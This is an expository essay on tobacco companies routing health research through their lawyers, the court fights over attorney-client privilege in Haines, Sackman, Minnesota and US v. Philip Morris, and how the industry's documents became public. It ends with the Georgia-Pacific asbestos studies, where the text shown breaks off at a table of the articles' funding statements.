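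In 1986, Wells asked Brown & Williamson's scientists to request status reports only on the most vital research. For each project it still wanted to follow, the company would receive a summary of about half a page twice a year. Wells worried that even these summaries might serve as "road maps for a plaintiff's lawyer". BAT, the parent company, could continue the other projects, but Brown & Williamson would have no reports on them to hand over, and its scientists would know less about cigarettes.

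R.J. Reynolds went further and generally did not allow research on smoking and health in its own laboratories, according to the Jones Day memo. But the documents do not show that lawyers were behind every study a company stopped, and the people named in the following episodes are executives and scientists. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's research director, wrote of a "gentlemans agreement" among the companies not to run biological experiments in-house. R.J. Reynolds ran some anyway, according to a 1970 memo by a BAT scientist that Gehan also cites. Philip Morris's president complained to his counterpart, and R.J. Reynolds closed its biological section, the memo says. In 1980 a Philip Morris research executive sent Lorillard a list of "Subjects To Be Avoided", which included new tests for carcinogens and any attempt to relate human disease to smoking.

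*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced the series of articles that includes Hanauer's, treats the steering of research as evidence that the companies believed smoking was harmful and addictive, on the grounds that if they had really doubted it, they would not have feared that new studies would help their opponents. But an honest doubter might still fear that a jury would misread an ambiguous result, and Hardy did complain in 1970 that jurors would not follow "subtle distinctions". Other company documents are better evidence of belief. In 1963, for example, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote privately that the company sold "nicotine, an addictive drug".

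### The "deadwood" memo

On January 17, 1985, as lawsuits multiplied, Wells wrote a memo about a conversation with Earl Kohnhorst, Brown & Williamson's vice president for research, development and engineering. Wells had marked with an X certain behavioural and biological studies that he considered "deadwood". He suggested that Kohnhorst's staff box them up and store them in the basement, and said the company would consider shipping them to BAT in England. He also suggested that Kohnhorst tell his staff they were clearing deadwood from the files, and said nobody should make "any notes, memos or lists" (quoted in Frontline's *Act III, Scene 2*).

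Wells also wanted the company to treat the Janus studies as deadwood. Janus was a secret biological research programme that BAT ran in Germany from 1965 to 1978, and its experiments confirmed that mice painted with tobacco tar developed tumours. Stephen Bundy, who taught legal ethics at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that if the papers were really deadwood, the company had no reason not to destroy them. The ban on lists is more suspicious, because a company doing a routine clear-out wants to know what it has removed. It is also odd for a lawyer to tell the head of research which studies have lost their scientific value.

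Nobody outside the company knows whether Kohnhorst followed the advice, and Brown & Williamson refused to say. The memo describes hiding records rather than destroying them, but that difference might not have helped the company much in New Jersey, one of the states where smokers were suing it. State law there made it a crime to conceal, remove or destroy a document in order to keep it out of a proceeding that the person believed was pending or about to begin. A company spokesman said attorney-client privilege covered the memo. Legal advice about keeping files can be privileged, but moving the boxed reports to the basement could not make them privileged.

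Other evidence of destruction is more direct. The Jones Day memo quotes a handwritten note in which Alan Rodgman, an R.J. Reynolds scientist, wrote that he had "destroyed reports and letters for legal reasons". BAT's Canadian affiliate, Imperial Tobacco, also destroyed research papers. Copies of sixty documents survived in BAT's files, including 47 original studies, most of which examined the biological effects of smoke and its ability to cause cancer.

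David Bernick, a defence lawyer at the Minnesota trial, said there was no evidence that lawyers had cleansed the companies' files. He told reporters that the companies had claimed privilege for the documents but had preserved them, according to Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted*. That is a fair point about the papers that reached the courtroom, but it is little evidence about any others, since a privilege log would not include a paper that someone had destroyed without recording it.

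### A laboratory in Cologne

Philip Morris bought INBIFO, a research laboratory in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary in 1970. A senior officer had recommended Cologne for "things which we are reluctant to do in this country". In 1977 Robert Seligman, Philip Morris's vice president for research and development, wrote that the company had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO". Data went through a Swiss affiliate instead. Ciresi and colleagues also quote an undated note from the files of Thomas Osdene, a former research director, with instructions to ship all documents to Cologne, keep them there, and send important letters to the writer's home, where he would "act on them and destroy". When the Minnesota lawyers asked Osdene about the note in 1997, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

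These papers show secrecy but not the reason for it. Letters from Shook, Hardy & Bacon more clearly connect the laboratory to lawsuits. In October 1990 the firm advised Philip Morris on whether American litigants could obtain research documents from foreign laboratories, and concluded that INBIFO's files were not immune. Yet in December 1993 INBIFO was still sending its final reports on US products to Philip Morris in Virginia for review and then taking them back, while the supporting data stayed in Cologne. This arrangement relied on distance and the formal separation between the companies rather than on privilege, but US courts often require a company to produce documents held by its wholly owned subsidiaries.

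### What the scientists wrote, and how the companies replied

Some scientists resented the lawyers' influence. According to an April 1978 note from Lorillard's files, the industry had "again abdicated" the direction of its research to "the 'Lawyers'". That year Sheldon Sommers, who chaired CTR's Scientific Advisory Board, suggested renaming CTR the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". CTR's lawyers were then reviewing grant proposals on nicotine and the nervous system, though affidavits for the defence said the lawyers' advice concerned antitrust law. G. Robert Di Marco, who became R.J. Reynolds's research director in 1982, recalled an understanding that on smoking and health "the lawyers controlled things".

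In 1976, S.J. Green, a BAT scientist, wrote that the companies denied that smoking caused disease in general because they hoped to avoid liability in particular cases. He thought this put them in a "peculiar position" when they had to discuss product safety, evaluate it or work with outside scientists. A company that can never admit that its product is hazardous will also struggle to direct research towards reducing the hazard.

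The companies replied that legal review was normal for an industry in their position. According to the defendants' affidavits in Gehan's report, at least one of the major manufacturers or their joint bodies had been facing a smoking lawsuit at every point since 1954. Appleton, a Brown & Williamson scientist who had worked at R.J. Reynolds in the late 1980s, testified that he saw nothing improper in lawyers advising scientists on their reports, especially if the lawyers found the reports ambiguous. McDermott, a lawyer at Jones Day, which represented R.J. Reynolds, argued in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* (2002) that four decades of lawsuits and regulation naturally produce many privileged documents.

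These arguments justify letting lawyers read research and advise on it, but not letting a lawyer decide whether a scientist may publish a way to remove carbon monoxide from smoke. Charles Blixt, R.J. Reynolds's general counsel, had a stronger argument when he said that the 1985 memo should have stayed privileged because lawyers had written it solely to develop defences in litigation. Interviewing employees to prepare a defence is ordinary legal work, and both *Upjohn* and *Hickman* support him unless the crime-fraud exception applies.

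## Did the tobacco companies' privilege claims hold up in court?

Privilege rules exist to protect papers like the interview notes behind the Jones Day memo. But in the 1990s the companies also claimed privilege for letters in which lawyers discussed which studies to fund, and for scientists' reports that had passed through a legal department. Judges ordered the companies to hand over such papers for two main reasons. Some papers had never been privileged, because a lawyer who picks a study is not giving legal advice or preparing a case. Others might have been privileged, but the companies had used their lawyers to deceive the public, so the crime-fraud exception applied. The finding of fraud did more damage to the industry's reputation, but it did not last in two of the four main cases.

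### Haines v. Liggett Group

In *Haines*, a smoking case in New Jersey, the plaintiff sought more than 1,500 documents about CTR and the cigarette companies. A special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to review the documents, found that attorney-client privilege covered them. Boyle later recounted that the magistrate judge agreed and found no fraud that would remove the protection.

In 1992 Judge H. Lee Sarokin reversed that decision. He asked whether the plaintiff had evidence that would support a theory of fraud if a jury believed it, and he read selected documents privately. He concluded that the companies had used CTR's good name to publicise research that their lawyers had secretly chosen to counter the evidence against smoking. *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government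 Reform and Oversight, quotes his remark that the documents spoke "in a voice filled with disdain for the consuming public".

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, vacated Sarokin's order the same year. He was reviewing a magistrate judge's decision and had relied on evidence the magistrate judge hadn't seen, which he wasn't allowed to do. The appeals court also held that a company must have a chance to answer a claim of fraud, with evidence and argument, before it loses the privilege. It reassigned the case to another judge because of the opening of Sarokin's opinion. Ciresi and colleagues quote his line that the tobacco industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation".

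None of this settled whether the documents were privileged. The plaintiff's lawyers, who had accumulated millions of dollars in fees, according to the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, asked to leave the case, and the court refused.

### Sackman v. Liggett Group

The 123 documents that Liggett withheld in *Sackman* had all been disputed in *Haines*, so Boyle was ruling on papers that the New Jersey special master had found privileged. Most were letters to or from lawyers about particular Special Projects. The rest were mainly minutes and agendas from meetings of general counsels or executives.

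He read them all and reached the opposite conclusion. New York law, which governed the attorney-client claim, protects a communication only if it is mainly legal in character. He found that the papers contained no legal advice and that the lawyers had acted in a "scientific, administrative, or public relations capacity". The joint-defence claim also failed, because it requires that at least one of the companies already have a valid claim to protection.

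For work product, he asked whether the authors had prepared the documents "principally or exclusively" to help with litigation. The papers contained no litigation strategy. Liggett stressed that the scientists were free to publish, but he counted this against the company. A lawyer who hires an expert for a trial normally keeps close control of the expert's report, so free publication made more sense if the companies mainly wanted publicity.

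In 1998 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, replaced that strict work-product test with the looser "because of" test in *United States v. Adlman*. Liggett would have had a better argument under the newer test but might still have lost, since a company that wants publicity would probably have paid for much of the research anyway.

New York courts can also set attorney-client privilege aside when strong public policy requires it, and Boyle held that protecting public health required it here. This part of the ruling is of little use in jurisdictions such as the District of Columbia, where need cannot overcome the privilege.

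Finally, the magistrate judge found probable cause to believe that Liggett had used Special Projects to deceive the public. Two months later, Judge Arthur Spatt vacated the whole order. Spatt had dismissed the plaintiffs' separate fraud claim and wanted the magistrate judge to reconsider the documents in that light, this time with CTR and four cigarette companies besides Liggett taking part. Liggett later found another 182 Special Projects documents.

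In his second opinion, Boyle (1997) held that none of the 305 documents was privileged. The new documents strengthened his view of the lawyers' aims. The lawyers favoured scientists who would publish articles or give speeches, and projects that linked smokers' diseases to other factors, such as air pollution or a person's job. Any help with lawsuits was "merely an incidental benefit".

But he withdrew the finding of fraud. The companies had produced letters in which CTR told Special Projects researchers to word any acknowledgment so that readers would not confuse their work with research done under the Scientific Advisory Board's grants. The letters were evidence against an intent to deceive. He decided that the plaintiffs had not met the "high burden of probable cause". Liggett still had to hand over the documents, because the ruling that they had never been privileged did not depend on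 fraud.

The companies won two smaller points. Liggett could black out passages that were not about Special Projects. Boyle refused to consider a Brown & Williamson document that a paralegal had stolen, holding that the theft and later publicity had not ended the company's privilege.

### The Minnesota case

In Minnesota, the companies withheld too many documents for the court to read them all. Their logs eventually listed more than 230,000. In May 1997, before the logs reached that size, Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick estimated that reading the documents at five minutes each would take 12,500 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one lawyer. He therefore told the special master, Mark Gehan, to rule on whole categories after reading a sample from each. According to Ciresi and colleagues, the companies declined to propose categories, so Fitzpatrick used the plaintiffs' list.

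Fitzpatrick had already found enough evidence of fraud to justify a closer look. Citing the Third Circuit's decision in *Haines*, he gave the companies a chance to rebut that evidence before Gehan.

The review began with the documents of Liggett, which had settled with the state and given up its privilege claims. The other companies objected, and Gehan agreed that Liggett could not waive a joint-defence privilege on their behalf. He then asked whether it was more likely than not that the companies had engaged in fraud, and that their lawyers' work had furthered it or was closely related to it. This is harder to show than probable cause, but he defined fraud broadly. He included misleading statements made to sell goods, which Minnesota's consumer law forbids whether or not they deceive anyone, and failures to do proper safety research or to warn customers.

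The companies won on CTR's ordinary grants. They submitted affidavits from scientists and CTR staff, and Gehan accepted that the industry had not corrupted the Scientific Advisory Board's choices. Reports by the US Surgeon General had cited more than 250 articles by CTR grant holders. Gehan also found no evidence that anyone had used Special Projects to suppress results, and noted that the companies claimed no privilege for the results. Sarokin had written that the label "special projects" shielded potentially adverse findings, but the fuller record favoured the industry on this point.

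Even so, Gehan held that the crime-fraud exception applied. The general counsels had effectively controlled the industry's research, apart from the board's grants. They had picked Special Projects for their "favorable prospects", while the companies kept telling the public that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. He did not think CTR's credit lines made much difference, because only an insider was likely to realise that a "Special Project" had not come from the board. Boyle had used CTR's letters to judge the industry's intent, whereas Gehan considered what a reader would believe. They reached opposite conclusions in the same year, which suggests that a finding of fraud can depend heavily on who makes it.

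His rulings on the Liggett documents were mixed:

| Subject of the documents | Privilege claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that other courts had found unprivileged | Refused | Never privileged; also crime-fraud |
| Scientific research | Refused | Never privileged; also crime-fraud |
| Special Projects and special accounts | Refused | Crime-fraud, if privileged at all |
| Public statements on smoking and health | Refused | Never privileged |
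| Children | Refused | Never privileged |
| Committee of Counsel | Upheld | Joint defence against lawsuits and regulation |
| Databases of medical literature | Upheld | Work product |
| Papers naming no lawyer | Upheld | Mainly legal in content |
| Additives, advertising and regulation | Upheld | Lawyers' responses to government |
| Discovery, environmental rules and other matters | Upheld | Legal advice and joint defence |

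Gehan based his rulings on what the documents contained, not on whether they named a lawyer. Most of the science papers in the sample were cover letters in which Liggett's research department sent findings to the company's general counsel. Gehan rejected the privilege claim for these because he saw no request for advice in them. He upheld the claim for papers that named no lawyer because they appeared to contain legal advice or legal work.

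In December 1997 Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendations with minor changes and ordered the companies to disclose 834 of the 2,000 or more Liggett documents. He also found that the industry's lawyers had abused the process and struck out the privilege claims to those documents as a penalty.

The other companies' documents came next. R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege for more than 2,500 reports by one scientist, Frank Colby, whom it described as a consultant to its legal department. A plaintiffs' lawyer asked Colby whether he had really written his analyses for the entire company. According to Ciresi and colleagues, he answered, "It was channeled through the lawyers."

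In February 1998 Gehan recommended disclosing four of the fourteen categories, about 39,000 documents. Fitzpatrick agreed in March. The Minnesota Court of Appeals had already held that the companies had waited too long to challenge the use of categories, and the US Supreme Court refused to halt the disclosure. The plaintiffs received the documents in April, and most of them soon became public. The documents were only about a sixth of those the companies had withheld.

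### Can research into a product's dangers be work product?

Minnesota's lawyers also argued, without relying on fraud, that research into a product's hazards is ordinary business, so a company cannot claim it as preparation for a lawsuit. They reasoned from the law's requirement that a manufacturer keep up with scientific knowledge of its product's hazards, whether or not anyone sues. As support, Ciresi and colleagues cited a Philip Morris document in which the company's research director, Helmut Wakeham, warned in 1964 that a failure to do medical research "could give rise to negligence charges".

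Fitzpatrick accepted that the companies had this duty and held that they could not use privilege to avoid disclosing hazards. He also objected to a company using favourable research in its advertising while withholding research that might contradict it. Gehan reasoned that if research directors had chosen the safety studies, a plaintiff could have obtained the papers about those choices, and he saw no reason for a different result when lawyers chose them.

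The argument has a gap, though, because the usual work-product test depends on what a company would have done without the threat of a lawsuit, which may differ from what it should have done. Gehan saw no evidence that the cigarette companies had done significant research of their own outside CTR, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. A company that does not otherwise study its product's dangers can say, perhaps truthfully, that it ran a particular study only because someone sued. To order disclosure, a judge would have to hold that a company cannot gain protection by neglecting its duty. Fitzpatrick's order leans toward that view, but a state trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

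### United States v. Philip Morris

Earlier judges had ruled before trial on whether a plaintiff could see particular documents. In 2006, after a trial, Judge Kessler ruled on whether the companies had broken federal racketeering law, and she treated their privilege claims as part of the evidence. She found that over about fifty years the companies had deliberately and improperly claimed privilege over many thousands of documents to keep them from regulators and from smokers who sued. She also found that lawyers had directed scientists' research, vetted their papers and played a central part in the fraud. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her judgment in 2009.

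Kessler's finding is the strongest against the practice because she had heard the companies' full defence at trial, while the judges in New York and Minnesota ruled before trial. It is less helpful to a judge deciding whether a single report is privileged, because she was describing a scheme that ran for decades rather than setting out a new test for privilege.

### Why fraud is the harder argument for later plaintiffs

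Plaintiffs who sue manufacturers outside the tobacco industry will usually find it easier to show that research was never privileged than that it furthered a fraud. In the tobacco cases, plaintiffs could compare decades of public denials with internal papers in which the companies admitted the danger, and few companies leave such a record. If a company sends its safety research through counsel but tells the public nothing false, the crime-fraud exception probably does not apply.

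The company can still lose its privilege claim, because the judge only has to decide what the lawyers were doing and why. Boyle reached the same conclusion on that question twice, the second time with more documents and more opponents. In *Burton v. R.J. Reynolds* (1997), a federal court in Kansas also rejected claims for research memos and for literature reviews that scientists had prepared at counsel's direction. A later ruling in that case called the company's arguments contrary to any reasonable application of either attorney-client privilege or work-product protection.

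However, this reasoning does not apply to real legal advice, even when the advice is bad for public health. Liggett had developed a cigarette that used the metal palladium to reduce harmful compounds in the smoke. According to a memo by its lawyers, the treatment prevented up to 100% of cancerous tumours in tests on mice. Liggett's general counsel, Joseph Greer, drafted an analysis of the legal risks of selling the cigarette, which he thought were serious, and Liggett never sold it. The Committee on Government Reform and Oversight presents his draft as evidence of possible fraud. A plaintiff could demand the tumour counts in any case, but Greer's analysis answered a legal question, so a plaintiff would probably need the crime-fraud exception to get it unless Liggett waived the privilege.

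A company with better legal advice could also avoid some of the tobacco companies' mistakes. Special Projects did not qualify as work product partly because the industry wanted the results published. If a company ordered a study only to defend a lawsuit, kept it within the legal team and used it for nothing else, most of the objections in *Sackman* would not apply. The plaintiff would then have to rely on the manufacturer's duty to study its product, or show that he needed the data and could not get the equivalent elsewhere.

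### Did the courts bend the rules for tobacco?

McDermott, who represented R.J. Reynolds, argued that courts had weakened privilege because the defendant was so unpopular. He thought an unpopular industry needs legal advice more than most, and that plaintiffs would later use the same tactics against others, such as health insurers.

McDermott's criticism is strongest on the Minnesota procedure. Philip Morris had about three hours to defend 175 sample documents, or about a minute each. The special master did not rule on every sample document separately, so a company could not always tell whether its own papers or a competitor's had caused the privilege claim for a whole category to fail. Fitzpatrick acknowledged that some properly privileged documents would be disclosed with the rest. McDermott puts the sample at 834 documents, less than half of one per cent of the total. Ciresi and colleagues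 give the same number for the Liggett documents that the court ordered disclosed, so one of the two figures may be wrong. McDermott's objection to the loose definition of fraud also has merit, since a company that fails to do research may be negligent without deceiving anyone.

The companies caused some of this trouble themselves. When they learned which documents were in the sample, they promptly withdrew many of their privilege claims to those documents, which suggests they had not chosen their claims carefully. Still, Fitzpatrick could have postponed the trial or limited the number of challenges. In the racketeering case, Kessler limited each side to 500 challenges a month.

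Hostility to tobacco does not explain the rulings as a whole. In *Sackman*, Boyle read the documents, applied tests from ordinary commercial cases, and withdrew his finding of fraud when the companies produced better evidence. The Third Circuit removed a judge from *Haines* because of what he had written about the industry. Even in Minnesota, the companies kept privilege over their lawyers' papers on advertising rules, regulation and the defence of lawsuits.

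McDermott also complained that the industry could never win permanently, because another plaintiff could challenge a claim that one court had upheld, but a document could not be made secret again once a court had released it. That was largely true in practice, though many judges tried to limit the effect. After Congress had subpoenaed and published many of the Minnesota documents, plaintiffs argued that the companies had waived privilege by handing them over. McDermott lists nine courts that found no waiver, several because the companies had acted under compulsion or had taken reasonable steps to protect their claims. Four courts did find a waiver, including the *Haines* court in October 2000, eight years after the Third Circuit had vacated Sarokin's order.

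## How did the tobacco documents become public?

The first big release of internal tobacco papers came from a leak. Before 1994, plaintiffs had seen very little of what the companies held. In the 1980s a federal court in New Jersey made the industry hand over thousands of pages in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, but Ciresi and colleagues found that Brown & Williamson had produced only 1,350 pages in all its lawsuits up to 1994, and that its parent, BAT, had produced none.

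### A box from "Mr Butts"

In 1988 the law firm Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, which represented Brown & Williamson, hired a paralegal named Merrell Williams to help review millions of pages of company records and pick out those that might hurt the company in court. The firm laid him off in 1992, but he kept copies of thousands of pages. Cummings and Pollay report in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* that Williams, a heavy smoker, learned in 1993 that he had a serious heart condition. He offered to return the papers, but he blamed his illness on the stress of reading them and threatened to sue the firm unless it settled. The firm sued him for theft instead.

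On May 12, 1994, a box of about 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The only return address was "Mr Butts", a cartoon character who represents the tobacco industry in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Reporters and Congressman Henry Waxman, who was leading hearings on the industry, also received papers. A week later, ABC broadcast the first national television story about the documents, according to *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (Glantz, 2025).

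Glantz let anyone who asked see the papers, as long as they did not name him. According to *Stubbing out the truth* (Glantz, 1996), Brown & Williamson assumed that the unnamed "professor" in the news was Richard Daynard, who specialised in tobacco lawsuits, and subpoenaed him. Daynard fought the subpoena for several months, until a court dismissed it. Meanwhile, Glantz had so many visitors that he gave the papers to the university library, which opened them to the public.

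In January 1995, Brown & Williamson found out where the documents were. A lawyer for a barber with lung cancer wanted to use them as evidence, and when the industry objected that they were secret, he replied that they were in a public library. The company demanded that the university return the "stolen" documents and reveal who had read them. It also sent private investigators to watch the people entering the archive. When the university refused its demands, the company sued.

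Brown & Williamson lost to the University of California, San Francisco, in three courts within five weeks. The San Francisco Superior Court ruled for the university on May 25, 1995, the Court of Appeal refused a restraining order on June 23, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on June 29, according to *University of California San Francisco's Brown & Williamson Collection*, a guide by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The university's library put the papers on the web in July.

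The university argued that it had done nothing wrong, that the First Amendment protected it, and that the papers were already in the public domain. By then so many other people had copies that an order to return them would have achieved little. But public access did less to weaken the claim of privilege. The judge in the barber's case was not persuaded by the argument about the library, and Boyle later held in *Sackman* that a paralegal's theft did not end the company's privilege. A court could therefore exclude a leaked letter that anyone could read online.

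Fear of a lawsuit delayed the book that Glantz and his colleagues wrote about the documents. More than thirty commercial publishers turned it down. Their lawyers thought Brown & Williamson would lose a libel suit, but that even a frivolous one would be expensive to defend. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* took the risk and gave almost all of its July 19, 1995 issue to the documents. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker with lung cancer, and Glantz wrote that the documents had played a key role.

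### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett was by far the smallest of the big cigarette makers. It probably had more to gain from settling than its rivals did, since a single large verdict could have bankrupted it. In March 1996 it settled with five of the states that were suing the industry over the cost of treating smokers, and a year later with many more. Its 1997 agreement with Minnesota required it to give up all its privilege claims.

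The first papers to come out covered Liggett's dealings with its own lawyers, because the other companies claimed a joint-defence privilege over about 2,400 Liggett documents. In June 1997 the Democratic staff of the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight published an analysis of some of the released papers. These included the memos on the palladium cigarette, and also showed lawyers censoring a letter to doctors about health risks because it could "knock the props from under us" in later lawsuits. The lawyers also reviewed research to make sure it would not "ricochet to our detriment". The staff warned that the joint-defence papers, which they had not obtained, might be more important.

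It took a court order in Minnesota to obtain the tobacco documents. Liggett, a cigarette maker that had switched sides, helped by giving the court a smaller set of documents to start with.

### Minnesota and the House Commerce Committee

The industry first offered Minnesota only the documents it had already produced in other lawsuits. Many observers thought these would be enough, since the New Jersey cases and the 1994 leak had revealed so much. Minnesota refused the offer, and the companies eventually produced about 35 million pages, nearly 9,000 times as many as were in the box from "Mr Butts".

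Since the 1980s, the tobacco companies' lawyers had been compiling indexes of the documents on smoking and health. Judge Fitzpatrick calculated that without the indexes, five lawyers working twelve hours a day would need nine years to read nine million pages at a minute per page. R.J. Reynolds said that its index had cost $90 million and claimed it was protected as attorney work product. The judge agreed that the lawyers had prepared the indexes for litigation, but he ordered the companies to hand over the facts in them, such as each document's date, author, recipients and title. He let them withhold anything that revealed a lawyer's thinking. The dispute took sixteen months and went as far as the US Supreme Court.

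In November 1997, Thomas Bliley, the Republican chairman of the House Commerce Committee, demanded the 834 Liggett documents that the special master, Gehan, had recommended disclosing. He was an unlikely person to do this, since he had a Philip Morris plant in his Virginia district and Deseret News' *Tobacco firms ordered to turn over papers* (1997) described him as one of the industry's staunchest allies. The companies held out, so he issued subpoenas on December 4 and received the papers the next day, according to CDC's *Committee on Commerce Tobacco Documents*. Fitzpatrick did not order their disclosure until December 16. Bliley soon put most of them on the internet.

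The larger batch, about 39,000 documents from the other companies, followed in the spring. On April 2, 1998, Justice Clarence Thomas refused to block Fitzpatrick's order. The companies then asked Justice Antonin Scalia, who referred the request to the full Supreme Court, which also refused it on April 6. The companies gave the documents to Minnesota's lawyers and, under another subpoena, to Bliley.

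Bliley's committee posted the documents on April 22, the same day the White House welcomed the release in its *Statement by the President* (1998). The CDC's guide gives the date as April 4, which must be wrong because the companies still had the papers then. According to Oncology News International's *Congress Posts 39,000 Tobacco Documents on the Internet*, Bliley said that Congress and the public needed the information before any vote on tobacco legislation.

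Bliley's decision mattered because a court order to produce documents gives them to the other side, not necessarily to the public. When Ciresi and colleagues wrote their account in 1999, visitors to the Minnesota depository still could not see the formerly privileged papers, but they could find them on the committee's website. The site had no search engine, so readers had to look up document numbers in the privilege logs, the lists the companies had drawn up to withhold the papers. Multinational Monitor observed that very few reporters or researchers had examined the papers carefully.

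A privilege log can reveal little about the documents it lists. R.J. Reynolds's log described one document as a report by a company scientist working "at the request of the legal department", which would help its lawyers give advice on "a smoking and health issue". It turned out to be "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", a 1955 report by Alan Rodgman. The report contained no legal analysis, and nothing on its title page indicated that he had written it for lawyers. Its account of the science was unremarkable by 1998, but in 1955 it would have been news that a cigarette company was collecting such evidence.

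### From warehouses to an online archive

Minnesota settled with the remaining companies on May 8, 1998. The settlement required two depositories for the documents the companies had produced, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England, for BAT's papers. Both had to stay open to the public for ten years. Later that year, in the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states' attorneys general, the main US companies also agreed to post their documents on their own websites.

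These arrangements were temporary. The companies could have taken the websites down in 2010, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*. The $15 million grant came from a foundation created by the Master Settlement Agreement. It paid for UCSF to host a permanent copy, which opened in 2002 with about 40 million pages. BAT had not signed the agreement and did not have to build a website. UCSF and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine therefore used charitable money to obtain copies of the Guildford papers, which they added to the collection in 2008. Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling extended the US companies' duty to disclose new litigation documents until 2021.

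The tobacco archive now holds about 14 million documents, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents*. It is part of a larger library that also covers drugs, chemicals and fossil fuels. Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* reports that the larger library had more than 26 million documents by the end of 2025. Some of the recent growth comes from sources other than the 1990s lawsuits, such as the millions of files that the e-cigarette maker Juul had to release under its settlements with states.

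The companies continued to claim privilege after the settlements. They must list the documents they withhold as privileged or as trade secrets, but they need not post them, so the archive has only an index entry with a picture of a lock for each one. After the Minnesota rulings, roughly 190,000 of the 230,000 documents in the logs were still secret. The companies have since dropped some of their claims, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library marks those papers as "formerly privileged". It also advises readers to look for an unrestricted copy of a locked document. This can work because the companies shared so many documents with each other. A letter to six general counsels, for example, went into six sets of files.

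The public archives cannot include documents that the companies destroyed. One of the papers released in Minnesota describes a 1986 meeting about preparing BAT's files for possible lawsuits. BAT's chairman did not want the company to appear to have adopted a destruction policy only once it faced litigation. The attendees therefore decided against a formal policy and agreed that the research centre would "spring clean" its loose papers, which could include destroying earlier drafts.

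### Luck, judges and a defector

The companies began paying for Special Projects in 1966. The table gives the time from then to each step towards disclosure.

| Date | Event | Years since 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Judge Sarokin rejects the privilege claims in *Haines*; an appeals court vacates his order | 26 |
| May 12, 1994 | The leaked papers reach Glantz | 28 |
| July 1995 | UCSF puts them on the web | 29 |
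| Spring 1997 | Liggett gives up its privilege claims | 31 |
| December 5, 1997 | Congress obtains the 834 Liggett documents | 31 |
| April 22, 1998 | The House Commerce Committee posts about 39,000 documents | 32 |
| May 8, 1998 | The Minnesota settlement creates the depositories | 32 |
| 2002 | UCSF opens the permanent archive | 36 |

The public waited 28 years for a first look at how the lawyers had run Special Projects and 32 years for most of the evidence. Rodgman's lung cancer report stayed secret for 43 years.

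The leak depended most on luck. A law firm happened to give a heavy smoker the job of reading the files, and the papers happened to reach a professor whose university was prepared to defend them in court. Liggett released its documents because it decided that its interests differed from the industry's, which is more likely when one member of a group is much weaker than the rest. A company that kept its research secrets to itself would not run the risk of a partner releasing them.

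Only the courts could force the companies to open their files on a large scale, and even the Minnesota case needed some luck. The state had the money and patience to fight privilege disputes that led to more than twenty court orders, while the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Haines* had run out of both. Congress acted on findings that the Minnesota court had already made, so it probably would not have known what to ask for without the lawsuit.

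### What the delay was worth

Privilege explains only part of the 32 years. For much of that time, few plaintiffs got far enough to ask for the papers, and the companies made lawsuits ruinously expensive for those who did. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that the company had won its cases by making the other side's lawyer spend all his money, not by spending all its own.

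The delay caused by privilege is easier to measure from 1992, when Sarokin ruled against the companies in *Haines*. The House committee posted its 39,000 documents six years later. Minnesota sued in August 1994 but did not receive the disputed papers until April 1998, well into the trial. Its lawyers had about a month to use them before the case settled. The settlement was worth an estimated $6.1 billion to the state over 25 years, so the delay did not save the companies from paying.

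Keeping documents secret did help the companies postpone paying damages. In 1960 a jury in *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds* found for the company, and the judge believed that the jurors had not accepted that smoking caused the plaintiff's cancer. R.J. Reynolds already had in its files Claude Teague's 1953 survey of published research, which linked smoking to lung cancer. Jurors might have given that research more weight if they had known that the company's own scientist found it persuasive. But the plaintiff could have cited the same research himself, so Ciresi and colleagues are too confident that such papers would have changed the verdict. A judge who rejects a privilege claim decades later can release the document to the next plaintiff, but cannot reopen the cases that juries decided without it.

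## Have other manufacturers run research through their lawyers?

By April 1998, when the Minnesota documents went online, any company's lawyers could read how the tobacco arrangement had worked and why judges had rejected it. Seven years later Georgia-Pacific, which makes paper and building products, began paying for studies of a product that had led to asbestos lawsuits against it. Its director of toxicology worked on the studies under an in-house lawyer. At the drug maker Merck, scientists did their own research on the painkiller Vioxx, and the legal department then edited what they wrote.

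### Georgia-Pacific's joint compound

Joint compound is the paste builders spread over the seams between sheets of drywall. Georgia-Pacific's old joint compound contained chrysotile, a form of asbestos. From 2005 the company paid about twenty experts to recreate it and test, among other things, how long its fibres stayed in the lungs and whether they caused disease. The experts published eight articles between 2008 and 2011.

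Georgia-Pacific gave Stewart Holm, its director of toxicology, special terms of employment so he could be an expert consultant for its in-house counsel. He co-wrote nearly all the articles. He testified that a company lawyer, Mary McLemore, was on the team that reviewed the manuscripts before the authors submitted them. For two articles he did not co-write, he joined online conferences of two to three hours on the drafts, and he understood that McLemore had held similar conferences with the authors. He said his own suggestions were basically for clarity.

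The trial judge, Justice Sherry Klein Heitler (2011), in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, set out the funding statement from each article.

| Articles | What the authors wrote about Georgia-Pacific | Did they mention its lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons; Jones (both 2011) | It funded the research but had no part in the design, analysis or manuscript | No |
| Three by Bernstein, Holm and others (2008–2011) | It gave a grant | No |
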